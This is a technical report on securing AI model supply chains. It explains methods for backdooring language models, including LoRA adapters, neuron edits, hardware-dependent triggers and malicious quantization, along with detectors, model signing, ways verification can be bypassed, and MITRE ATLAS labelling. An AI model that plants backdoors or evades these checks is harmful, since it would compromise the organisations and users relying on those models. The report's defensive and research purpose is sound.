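new weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 numbers together, or 0.8% as many. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) puts the typical size of an adapter at 1% to 2% of the model. Adapters usually come as safetensors files, so they pass a scan for hidden code. They also arrive through channels that a company may not monitor, for example attached to a proposed code change.

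An adapter's small size helps a detector, because the adapter contains only what somebody has changed. CrowdStrike announced a two-stage approach to finding backdoored LoRA models before deployment in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026). *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that reads the adapter's weights without running the model. It calculates how the strength of each change to the four attention weight matrices is spread over different directions. Backdoored adapters show a consistent pattern in this spread that differs from that of harmless ones.

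The researchers tested this on three small language models from different families. For each model, they used 400 harmless adapters to set the normal range and 100 poisoned ones, with both rare-word and contextual triggers. The detector cleanly separated the two groups for all three models. This is encouraging, particularly for contextual triggers, which are hard to find by trying prompts. But a company would need its own collection of harmless adapters for the model it uses, and real adapters vary more than a prepared set. Attackers are also adapting. *Causal Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open Weight LoRA Models* presents an attack that resists leading defences better than earlier ones.

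### Backdoors made without training

In November 2026, TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* covered a Microsoft attack that needs no model training. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, found neurons, the small calculating units of a network, that normally do almost nothing, and rewrote a few so that each forces the next piece of a malicious command when the trigger is present. A seven-piece command needs about seven neurons.

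The attack changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the final block of an 8-billion-weight model for operating a computer terminal. The command appeared in at least 98.8% of test runs with the trigger, and in none of the harmless runs that were checked. The attack was less reliable on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, where it worked 51% of the time with 23 training samples and 84% with about 2,400. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, discovered the central idea by itself.

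Ordinary testing before release would probably miss such a backdoor. Microsoft's own trigger scanner might miss it too, because it depends on the model having memorised poisoned training examples, and here there may be none. But the edits leave a recognisable structure. Detectors built by AI agents without access to a clean version of the model flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. At that rate, a company that checks 200 clean models a year would get about 19 false alarms, and investigating them would be a lot of work because there is no easy way to confirm or dismiss one.

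AI agents can now also make the edits. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Bagchi (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to backdoor models that read both images and text. The agents changed the weights directly and designed a visual trigger that people can't see. The trigger worked 93% to 100% of the time on content moderation and 78% to 100% on reading text in images, while accuracy on normal images held up. Poisoning a model, which used to require data and training, may now take little more than a request to an agent.

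The trigger can also be the hardware the model runs on. Different chips can round the same calculation slightly differently, and *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a model that exploits this. The backdoor stays dormant on an Nvidia GPU, but the same weights lead to a system command on an Apple computer. CertiK recommends auditing a model on the hardware where it will run. Otherwise, a company that tests on rented servers and deploys to staff laptops could miss the backdoor.

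### What "detects backdoors" can mean

The methods with published tests need different access, and their testers started with different knowledge:

| Method | What it needs | Triggers tested | What the testers had to start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | Model files and the means to run them | Two fixed phrases | The type of harmful behaviour, used for the verdict |
| Word look-up in *ToxScreen* | The means to run the model many times | Mostly words and phrases | The behaviour, the position and a list containing the trigger |
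| Weight-space LoRA detector | Adapter weights only | Rare words and contextual triggers | 400 harmless adapters for the same model |
| Detectors for edited neurons | Model weights | Those of the one attack | The structure that the attack leaves |

A vendor can truthfully say that its product detects backdoors even if it covers only one of these cases. Palo Alto Networks has a category for backdoor threats, but its only documented backdoor rule checks the architecture. A language model in safetensors format has no stored graph for that rule to check, so a sleeper agent could pass. For a flagged model, the company suggests considering conversion to safetensors, among other steps. Conversion would remove a malicious path in the graph, provided the new architecture came from a trusted source, but would preserve anything hidden in the weights.

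A buyer can test the claim. Hughes and colleagues have released all their backdoored models and also trained clean controls. The buyer could give the vendor an unlabelled mix of clean and backdoored models, including some that react to a subject instead of a phrase. If the product finds only the models that respond to "pls", the buyer will know that it misses backdoors triggered by a subject.

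## Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Scanners and backdoor detectors assess whether a model is harmful, and all of them make mistakes. Checking a signature answers the easier question of whether the files on a company's disk are the ones a particular publisher released. The answer is almost certain if the company knows which publisher to expect and the signature covers every file that affects the model's behaviour, but both conditions are harder to meet than they sound.

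### One signature for a whole folder

If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights of one release with the prompt template of another, and every signature would still be valid. Model signing therefore treats the folder as a unit:

1. The publisher's program hashes every file in the folder.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
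4. The publisher puts the manifest and the signature in one small file, often named model.sig, and releases it beside the model.
5. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

In the last step the signature has to come first, because an attacker who could rewrite the manifest could make it match any files.

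The common format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of the signing tool in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, who work for Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, announced the format itself that June in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). OMS accepts any kind of model file and leaves the model unchanged, so a publisher can add a signature to a model already on a hub.

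An OMS signature file has three layers, the innermost of which is the manifest. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the second layer joins the manifest to its signature so that publishers don't have to ship two files. The outer layer adds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate, which is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular person or organisation.

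Maruseac and colleagues call OMS "ready for adoption today", but Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the main program for creating and checking these signatures, was still listed as alpha software that October.

### Signing with a login instead of a stored key

A publisher who signs in the traditional way has to guard a secret key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. OMS supports traditional keys, including keys on special hardware, and a "keyless" method from Sigstore, OpenSSF's free signing project.

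Keyless signing uses a key only briefly. The signer runs a command that opens a login page from Google, GitHub or Microsoft. After the login, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to the signer's account. The command then signs the manifest with that key and records the event in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. Automated systems can also sign, for example under the name of a particular build script on GitHub.

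Google (2025) recommends this method as the default because publishers have no long-lived secrets to manage and anyone can audit the log. Google also states that the log ensures every user gets exactly the same model. This is an overstatement, because a publisher could still sign two versions and send them to different people. Both signatures would be in the log, though, so somebody could discover the deception.

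The log helps only if people read it, because an attacker who takes over a publisher's account can produce valid signatures. Sigstore therefore advises publishers to watch for unexpected entries under their own name. Signing also raises a small privacy concern. Sigstore's tool for signing other software warns users that their email address may go into the public log and that Sigstore can't remove it later. A company that doesn't want to publish a record of its internal models can run a private Sigstore service or use traditional keys.

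### Three ways to tamper with a signed folder

Suppose a publisher signs a folder of three files from the account models@example.org. The manifest would look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters:

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| config.json | 7c1e02ab |
| model.safetensors | a94b6f10 |
| tokenizer.json | 03df88c5 |

A user downloads the folder and runs the verification command, naming models@example.org as the expected signer and Google as the login provider. The result depends on what an attacker has done to the folder:

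| Change | Signature and signer | Files | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Valid, expected signer | All three match | Pass |
| One byte of the weights altered | Valid, expected signer | model.safetensors has a different hash | Fail |
| A script, load_model.py, added | Valid, expected signer | Three match, but the fourth is not in the manifest | Fail by default |
| Weights altered and the whole folder signed again from another account | Valid, wrong signer | Not compared | Fail |

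In the first attack, the attacker could put the new hash of the weights into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest.

The second attack leaves every signed file intact, but the program still detects it by making a fresh manifest of the whole folder and comparing that with the signed one. Users can turn this protection off with an option, described in Sigstore's *Releases*, to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the signed manifest. The option is convenient for somebody who keeps notes beside a model, but it would also let the folder containing load_model.py pass, and the signature would not protect a user who then ran the script.

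The third attack produces a mathematically valid signature and fails only because the user named the right signer. The program can't choose the signer for the user, and Sigstore says there are "no sensible defaults" for this. IBM, for instance, tells users of its Granite models to expect a signature from Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

Users should get the signer's name from somewhere other than the page that offers the model. The people who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed their malicious repository from their own account, and verification would then have succeeded for any visitor who copied the signer's name from the fake page.

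### Who signs, and where companies check

According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its NGC Catalog with OMS. NVIDIA's NIM software, which customers can use to run the models, automatically checks the hashes of downloaded files, but customers have to verify the signatures themselves.

To do so, a customer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the same command as in the example. NVIDIA's instructions fetch the certificate from the catalogue's own web service, so somebody who took control of the service could replace all three files together. A customer who downloaded them all afresh would not notice. Customers should therefore fetch the certificate once and keep it. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the verification program, since a fake one could report any model as valid.

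HiddenLayer helped to develop OMS, but its product page advertises records more than signatures. The page illustrates the model genealogy feature with the labels "config modified" and "weights changed". A tool could produce both labels by comparing the manifests of two versions. The labels would be useful to a company that expected only the configuration to change, although they don't show whether a change was harmful.

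Model hubs could make signature checks routine. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle verify model signatures at upload, or sign models that arrive unsigned. A hub's signature would be weaker evidence than the publisher's, because it could show only that the file had not changed since it reached the hub. OpenSSF recommends checking again when a company chooses a model to deploy and when it uses one model to build another.

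Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs over a cluster of machines. Kubernetes can check each request to start a program against the company's rules, which is called an admission check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that uses this check. When somebody asks to start a model server with the right label, the add-on inserts a step that verifies the model's signature before the server starts. Red Hat includes the add-on in a commercial product.

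Admission checks alone can miss changes to a model's files. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines this problem in KServe, a widely used program for running models on Kubernetes. If a company packages its model the same way as its software, the request to run it can include a hash that identifies the exact contents, and an admission check can verify it. But most requests contain only an address in cloud storage or on a model hub. KServe downloads the files after the admission check, and an attacker may have changed them in the meantime. Two of the four delivery methods that Kliukovkin compares have this problem.

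Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe verify the files as it downloads them. The developers are still reviewing the proposal, whose details show how a signature check can go wrong:

- An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature, so a missing signature has to stop the model from starting. The same attacker can then keep the model offline, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm.
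- An attacker can substitute an old version with a known flaw, or another model from the same publisher. Both have genuine signatures, so the company's rules must give the model's name and version as well as the signer.
- Another program with access to the same files can alter them after the check. If the model server crashes and restarts, it may load the altered files without a new check.

### What it costs to hash a large model

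Signing takes almost no time, because a manifest is tiny even for an enormous model. Nearly all the cost comes from reading and hashing the weights, and it depends heavily on when the program does this. Kliukovkin measured it on a rented server:

| Size of model | Download only | Hash during download | Hash after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s |

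Hashing during the download added no measurable time, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing the larger model afterwards added 20 minutes, or 53%. Most of that was spent waiting for the disk, since reading 140 gigabytes a second time takes 18 minutes at the server's limit of about 131 megabytes per second. A faster disk would reduce the delay, but a company can avoid it by hashing during the download. The test did not include checking the signature, which can require a short exchange with Sigstore's servers.

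A check at download cannot detect later changes to a model that sits on a disk for months. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, argue for checking a model every time it is loaded, citing an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. They found that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion weights. Their program, Sentry, does the hashing on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model.

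An ordinary hash processes a file from beginning to end, so thousands of GPU cores can't share the work. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes the blocks in parallel. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. The fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The 269-fold gain was with SHA-3, a hash algorithm that the CPU ran slowly. With SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special circuits for, the same GPU was at most 30 times as fast. That would still cut a wait of many seconds to about one second.

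Sentry's result differs from the ordinary hash of the same file, so a publisher would have to sign it separately. It also covers only the weights in the GPU's memory, so the tokenizer, prompt template and loading code would still need the usual checks.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a similar design from Intel, meant to stop an attacker from altering a model after the main processor has checked it but before the GPU runs it. The paper's time estimates are rough. It says hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes, but it also estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is only 18 to 36 seconds per model, or about a minute for 100 gigabytes. Either figure is tolerable for a company that loads a few models a week, so GPU hashing makes more sense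 for one that starts new copies of its models all day.

### Files outside the signature

A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's key or account signed the manifest and that the listed files have not changed since, but it can't show that the files are safe. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) therefore leaves users to decide whom to trust. If a signer's claim proves false, users can trust that signer less in future. Signatures therefore help assign blame, but they don't protect the first people harmed.

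Even an honest publisher's signature may not cover every file that matters. An application usually runs its model through a wrapper, which is a script that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and keeps the script's settings in a metadata file. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered these two files but not the model. They hid a marker in the wrapper and put two codes in the metadata. Each time the application ran, the wrapper calculated one code from the marker and a secret key, and the other from its own text. If both matched the metadata, the wrapper changed the model's answer, for example by adding a banner. Somebody who inspected only one of the files could not see the whole attack.

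In the main test, on five models, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of answers with no defence. When the researchers added a signature check that covered the weights and software packages but not the wrapper or metadata, the change still appeared in 75% to 82% of answers. The drop is puzzling, since the check should have no effect on the two files it does not cover. The paper attributes figures below 100% to how each task formats, reads and filters its answers. The result is good evidence that partial signing fails to stop the attack, but not that it weakens the attack. Signing all the files would block the attack, because the altered wrapper would no longer match its hash.

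Ordinary quality tests would probably not detect the change. Scores moved by less than two percentage points on six of seven standard tests, which covered tasks such as arithmetic and news classification. The seventh test compared the exact wording of picture captions, so the added text lowered the score.

The attack is less practical than it looks from these numbers. The secret key is not in the published files, so the attacker also has to get it into the settings of the victim's application. A simpler wrapper could work without the key but would be easier to spot. The payloads were also mild. Attempts to reorder the sources in an answer worked less than 1% of the time because few answers listed any sources.

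The signing program covers every file in the model's folder unless the signer excludes some. An example in Sigstore's documentation leaves out README.md, which is harmless because that file isn't used when the model runs, but the same setting could exclude a prompt template. Wrappers are a bigger problem because they are often part of the application and stored in another folder, so the model publisher's signature doesn't cover them. A company that writes or adapts a wrapper has to sign it itself.

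### A signed original and its quantized copies

Many people never run the weights that the publisher signed. They download a quantized model, often in GGUF format, which somebody else has made from the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether anyone can confirm that such a copy is genuine. They describe quantization as a function:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

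| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q | The quantized file |
| T | The quantization procedure |
| W | The original weights |
| θ | The recipe, which sets the number format for each tensor |
| C | Calibration data, which measure how much each weight matters |
| M | Other components, such as the tokenizer and prompt template |
| E | The build environment: the version of the quantizing program, the compiler, the type of processor and their settings |

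The publisher's signature on W doesn't cover Q, which is a different file with a different hash. The person who made Q could sign it, but this would show only who released it. Someone who put a backdoor in Q could also sign it validly. To link Q to W, a user has to rerun the procedure on the signed weights and confirm that the output has the same hash as Q.

This method already works for ordinary software. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has made more than 96% of its packages reproducible, so anyone can rebuild them from source code and get the same bytes. But the method only works when the same inputs produce the same file every time, and with quantization they often don't.

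The cause is rounding. Llama.cpp, the program that Liu and Tsai studied, divides the weights into small blocks. In a typical 4-bit file, it stores a short code for each weight and a scale for each block, and the model later recovers each weight as roughly the scale times the code. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.02 − 1.02 = 0. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0001. Such a small difference can make the program choose another scale, which changes the codes stored in the block.

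Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found a suitable file in 198. None recorded enough information for someone else to repeat the quantization with certainty. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but no file or model page fully recorded the build environment, partly because GGUF has no standard field for it. Nineteen pages gave the llama.cpp version. These gaps reflect poor record-keeping and do not suggest that any of the files is fake.

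The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, all by the same publisher, whose pages were unusually informative:

| What they used | Exact matches out of 8 |
|---|---|
| The information on the model page | 1 |
| The same, plus the recipe and the rounding setting, on an Intel-type (x86) processor | 7 |
| The same, on an Arm processor | 5 |

Most of the files failed at first because the publisher had not used the standard recipe. Each model's page listed a common 4-bit format, but the publisher had stored some tensors at higher precision. The researchers could copy the full recipe from the finished file's header. On Arm processors, they also had to switch off the merged rounding step.

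The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor it is built on. None of the researchers' six configurations reproduced it, and the best matched only 170 of its 339 tensors. The two extra failures on Arm were harmless because they involved blocks of zeros that the two types of processor write differently, although the values are the same.

A patient user can therefore verify some files by guessing the environment, and Liu and Tsai count at least 3 of the 198 that pass this way. A match found by guessing is as convincing as any other, but if no guess produces a match, the user can't tell whether the file was tampered with or the guesses were wrong.

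Calibration data cause another problem because they can be hard to reproduce exactly. Liu and Tsai recalculated them for one model from the same text that the publisher had used. None of the 186 entries came out identical, and a typical entry differed by about 0.005%. Using the new data changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. For others to be able to check a quantized model, the publisher must therefore release the exact calibration file and include its hash in the signed record. None of the signing or record-keeping standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires this.

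#### Why an approximate match is not enough

Liu and Tsai tested whether a user could safely accept a copy that is nearly identical to the rebuilt one, using a model with 1.5 billion weights. Differences caused only by the environment were usually much smaller than the changes an attacker would make by altering codes at random. But a user who didn't know the environment had to tolerate so much variation that an attacker could hide about two million small edits.

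The researchers made a few well-chosen edits to the numbers for a single word, so small that all three of their statistical tests missed them. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same method failed to change the answer on another prompt.

Checking a random sample of blocks is no better against such an attack. If the attacker has changed *m* blocks and the user checks a fraction *s* of all the blocks, the chance of catching at least one changed block is about 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*. With ten changed blocks and a 1% sample, the chance is under 10%.

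The better remedy is to make quantization repeatable. Switching off the merged rounding step gave identical files on both types of processor for every format in the researchers' main comparison. It made the test model's predictions 0.06% worse, too little to distinguish from chance. In September 2026, llama.cpp left that step on by default. Liu and Tsai also want whoever quantizes a model to sign a manifest of all the inputs. Volunteers could then rebuild the file and post the results in a public log, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to rebuild it themselves.

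Even a perfect match proves only that somebody quantized the signed weights honestly. An earlier attack, *Mind the Gap*, starts with original weights that behave well at full precision but turn malicious when quantized, even honestly. Rebuilding the file would reproduce the malicious behaviour exactly. A company that plans to run a quantized model therefore has to test that version rather than rely on tests of the original.

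### AI bills of materials

A manifest identifies a model's files but doesn't record how the model was made. Two other kinds of record are meant to fill this gap. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the signing project's website, ralphbean distinguishes a provenance record, which describes how somebody built the model, from an AI bill of materials, which lists the model's components, its training datasets, the foundation model it started from and its software dependencies.

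No single party can fill in all of this reliably:

| Entry | Who can supply it | How a buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Files and their hashes | Anyone who has the model | Hash the files again |
| Software the model needs | A scanner can find some of it in the code and configuration | Run the model in isolation and see what it loads |
| Original or "parent" model | The publisher | Repeat the conversion, if the publisher has recorded every input |
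| Training datasets | Whoever trained the model | Not from the model's files alone |

A security product can produce the first two entries automatically. HiddenLayer says its bill of materials breaks down a model's files, metadata and supporting components. On the same page, the company complains that vendors won't share their training data or fine-tuning methods. For a model from such a vendor, an automatically generated bill can only omit the datasets or repeat what the vendor has disclosed.

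The two main formats for these bills of materials are CycloneDX and SPDX. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif objects that both formats describe a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. The proposal would use hashes to link each stage of a model's life to the next, from its training data to its answers. Liu and Tsai note that for quantized models, the proposal records the hashes of the original, the copy and the quantizing program. They find this insufficient because a program's hash identifies it but doesn't provide the information needed to build an equivalent program on another type of computer.

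OMS may eventually carry some of this information itself. Its format has an optional section for extra fields, and Maruseac and colleagues plan to add training data sources, the model's version and the hardware used. A signature would then show who had made these statements and that nobody had changed them since, but not whether they were true.

If a publisher lists a training dataset only by name, a buyer can't tell which version the publisher means or whether someone has poisoned it. If the publisher also gives a hash, anyone with a copy of the dataset can confirm that it is the same one and examine it. But the hash can't show whether the publisher also trained the model on other data.

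## Mapping findings to MITRE ATLAS

A company that uses several of these checks gets findings described in different terms. When a pickle file runs code on loading, HiddenLayer reports "Arbitrary Code Execution", Hugging Face may mark the file unsafe, and Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models* assigns the identifier PAIT-PKL-100. Many vendors add a MITRE ATLAS label so that an analyst can see that such alerts concern the same kind of attack. Counting these labels is a poor way to measure protection.

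### How the catalogue is built

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works mainly for the US government, began ATLAS in October 2020 as a counterpart to ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS groups attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal at a given moment) and then by technique (a method of reaching that goal). Many techniques have sub-techniques. For example, the tactic Initial Access, or getting into the victim's system, includes the technique AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010). Its sub-technique Model (AML.T0010.003) covers attacks that arrive in a downloaded model.

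The data file for ATLAS version 2026.07 lists 16 tactics (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, so security staff will know most of the terms. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the target model to practise on. ATLAS also contains mitigations, which are defences against the techniques, and case studies, which break down an incident or demonstration into the techniques involved.

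The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives the counts for September 2025, and EC-Council, a company that certifies security professionals, gives more recent ones:

| | September 2025 | EC-Council's count |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 112 (66 + 46) | 170 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

EC-Council calls all 170 entries techniques, but the number almost certainly includes sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them for AI agents and language models. They also report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases.

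Since September 2025, each ATLAS technique has had a maturity rating based on the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked on a realistic system, for instance in a security exercise, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. Embedding malware in a model file is Realized, changing a model's architecture is Demonstrated, and tampering with the hardware supply chain is only Feasible.

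MITRE's ratings can be wrong. It rates Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as only Feasible, but the same entry describes criminals who impersonated executives and caused businesses significant losses, and cites a reported $25 million fraud at the engineering firm Arup. A low rating alone is therefore not a good reason for a company to ignore a technique.

### From a finding to its labels

HiddenLayer has attached an ATLAS technique and tactic to each detection since September 2024. The labels depend on the category of the detection, as HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* sets out:

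| Category | What the scanner looks for | Severity | ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Code Execution | Code that runs on loading | Critical | AML.T0010, AML.T0011, AML.T0050 |
| Arbitrary Read Access | A way to steal data on loading | High | AML.T0010 |
| Decompression Vulnerabilities | Archives that exploit flaws in unpacking software | High | AML.T0010 |
| Graph Payload | Hidden behaviour in the computation graph | High | AML.T0018.001 |
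| Network Requests | Contact with other computers on loading | High | AML.T0010 |
| Suspicious Functions | Functions that an attacker could combine with others | High | AML.T0010 |
| Denial of Service | A model that disrupts the system loading it | Medium | AML.T0010 |
| Directory Traversal | Unauthorised access to files elsewhere on the system | Medium | AML.T0010 |
| Repository Sideloading | Instructions to load code from an unexpected place | Medium | None |
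| Suspicious File Format | Altered data structures that may help an attack evade detection | Medium | AML.T0010 |
| Embedded Payloads | Malware stored in the tensors | Low | AML.T0010 |

The table is undated, but its severities match changes HiddenLayer made in March 2025, so it is no older than that. It may be incomplete, since HiddenLayer's April 2025 release notes mention another category, Model Backdooring.

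The "hello world" pickle from earlier in this report falls into the first category and gets three technique labels, one for each step of an attack. The attacker gets into the company through a downloaded model (AML.T0010), someone at the company loads the model (AML.T0011), and the pickle passes a command to the operating system's shell (AML.T0050). HiddenLayer assigns the first step to the tactic Initial Access (AML.TA0004) and the other two to Execution (AML.TA0005).

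The four technique numbers in HiddenLayer's table are all still in ATLAS, but two of the names have changed:

| Number | Name in HiddenLayer's table | Name in ATLAS 2026.07 | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0010 | ML Supply Chain Compromise | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Realized |
| AML.T0011 | User Execution | User Execution | Realized |
| AML.T0050 | Command and Scripting Interpreter | Command and Scripting Interpreter | Demonstrated |
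| AML.T0018.001 | Backdoor ML Model: Inject Payload | Manipulate AI Model: Modify AI Model Architecture | Demonstrated |

The first change is trivial, but the second could mislead readers. The old name for AML.T0018.001, "Inject Payload", suggests hidden code, which now has its own number, AML.T0018.002 (Embed Malware). HiddenLayer uses AML.T0018.001 for an altered computation graph, which the new name describes much better.

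ATLAS now has more exact labels for the pickle too. The Embed Malware entry mentions pickle files with unsafe calls. AML.T0010.003 identifies the model as the compromised part of the supply chain, and AML.T0011.000, Unsafe AI Artifacts, covers a user loading a harmful model file. An analyst could reasonably choose these labels instead of HiddenLayer's, so two products can give the same file different labels that are both correct.

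MITRE also retires technique IDs. AML.T0019, which used to stand for publishing poisoned datasets, is no longer in the file, and other entries now refer to AML.T0115.000 instead. Because releases are monthly, a company that stores ATLAS labels should record the version with them, or its old and new reports will gradually stop matching.

### What happens when someone counts the labels

Nine of HiddenLayer's 11 categories carry AML.T0010, and for eight of them it is the only technique. That makes sense, because almost anything wrong with a downloaded model is a supply-chain problem. But it means that the number of techniques reveals very little about the scanner, and the result depends on what one counts:

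| What someone counts | Result for HiddenLayer's table |
|---|---|
| Detection categories with an ATLAS label | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Tactics with at least one detection | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Techniques and sub-techniques with at least one detection | 4 of 170 (2%) |

Both the first and last figures are accurate, but the first favours HiddenLayer and the last favours its competitors. HiddenLayer could raise the last figure from four entries to seven by adding the three more exact labels for the pickle, without changing the scanner's code. Extending the scanner to recognise a hundred new pickle attacks would leave the figure unchanged. The percentage can also fall without any change to the product if ATLAS adds entries; four entries were 3.6% of ATLAS in September 2025.

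Covering a higher percentage of ATLAS techniques isn't necessarily a sensible goal. ATLAS includes techniques that a model scanner can't be expected to detect, such as searching a victim's published research, renting servers and sending phishing messages.

The labels also don't show how common an attack is. All 91 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found ran code on loading. A tool with labels for a hundred other techniques might have stopped none of them, while one that reliably caught such code would have stopped them all despite covering only a handful of ATLAS entries.

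MITRE's own staff warn against reading too much into this kind of count. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, discusses charts on which security teams colour each ATT&CK technique green if they have a detection rule for it. In her example, an attacker can create a scheduled task in Windows through PowerShell, the Registry, a command-line program or an XML file. A team with a rule that detects only one of these methods would still colour the whole technique green.

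Feffer proposes listing the distinct ways to carry out a technique, which she calls implementations, and counting how many the rules detect. If the rules detect two of eight implementations, coverage is 2/8. She also rates each detection for robustness (how hard it is for an attacker to avoid) and precision (how well it separates attacks from normal activity). MITRE CTID's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* applied the method to 144 detection rules for Windows security logs and found that ATT&CK labels alone did not show the depth or quality of coverage.

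The same reasoning applies to model scanners, although MITRE's tool for calculating the scores was built around Windows logs. In the test by Liu and colleagues, none of the four scanners covered more than 3 of the 22 routes to a hidden pickle, yet any of them could be described as detecting Unsafe AI Artifacts. By Feffer's measures, matching the name `os.system` is precise but not robust, while watching for the system call `execve` is more robust but less precise.

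### Labels and severity

ATLAS has no severity rating for techniques, so the severities in HiddenLayer's table follow the company's own risk taxonomy. The nine categories labelled AML.T0010 range from Low to Critical, so an analyst can't use the label to decide which alert to deal with first.

A technique's maturity doesn't determine the severity of a finding. HiddenLayer rates malware in the tensors as Low although its technique is Realized, and a graph backdoor as High although its technique is only Demonstrated. Both ratings are defensible, because malware in the tensors needs another program to run it and a graph backdoor doesn't.

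A label also doesn't show that an attack took place. HiddenLayer notes that the functions in its Suspicious Functions category are not inherently malicious. If one of them turns up in a harmless model, the alert still carries the label for a supply-chain compromise, which MITRE rates as Realized. Managers reading a report could easily mistake this kind of false alarm for a confirmed attack.

### What the labels are good for

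Labels help most when a company has several tools and teams. An alert marked Reverse Shell (AML.T0072) should go to the people who can disconnect a computer from the network, and one marked Modify AI Model Architecture to engineers who can examine the model. For many techniques, ATLAS also gives the matching ATT&CK number, such as T1059 for AML.T0050, so a security team can reuse procedures it already has. AML.T0010 alone is too broad for sorting alerts this way, and a company that uses HiddenLayer's scanner would do better to sort by HiddenLayer's own categories.

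ATLAS is also a useful checklist for finding attacks that a company has no check for. The entries most relevant to a model before release include these:

| Technique | Maturity | Check that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Realized | Dataset tests and records of origin |
| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Demonstrated | Backdoor detectors |
| Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001) | Demonstrated | Graph scan |
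| Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002) | Realized | Static and dynamic scans |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) | Demonstrated | Signature that covers the template; inspection of the template |
| Masquerading (AML.T0074) | Realized | Signature from the expected publisher; exact version |
| LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) and LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Realized | Adversarial testing |

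A company that only scans pickles would have a check for only one row. It might not have considered the attack described in the Masquerading entry. When a publisher deletes or renames an account on a site such as Hugging Face, an attacker can register the old name, and programs that still use the old address may download the attacker's files.

In July 2026, MITRE added Modify Prompt Construction Logic, which covers tampering with a prompt template or tokenizer settings. It also updated Unsafe AI Artifacts to make clear that an artifact can be harmful without exploiting a software flaw. None of HiddenLayer's 11 category definitions clearly covers a template that changes the model's answers but runs no code. A customer who compared the table with the new version of ATLAS would know to ask HiddenLayer about such templates.

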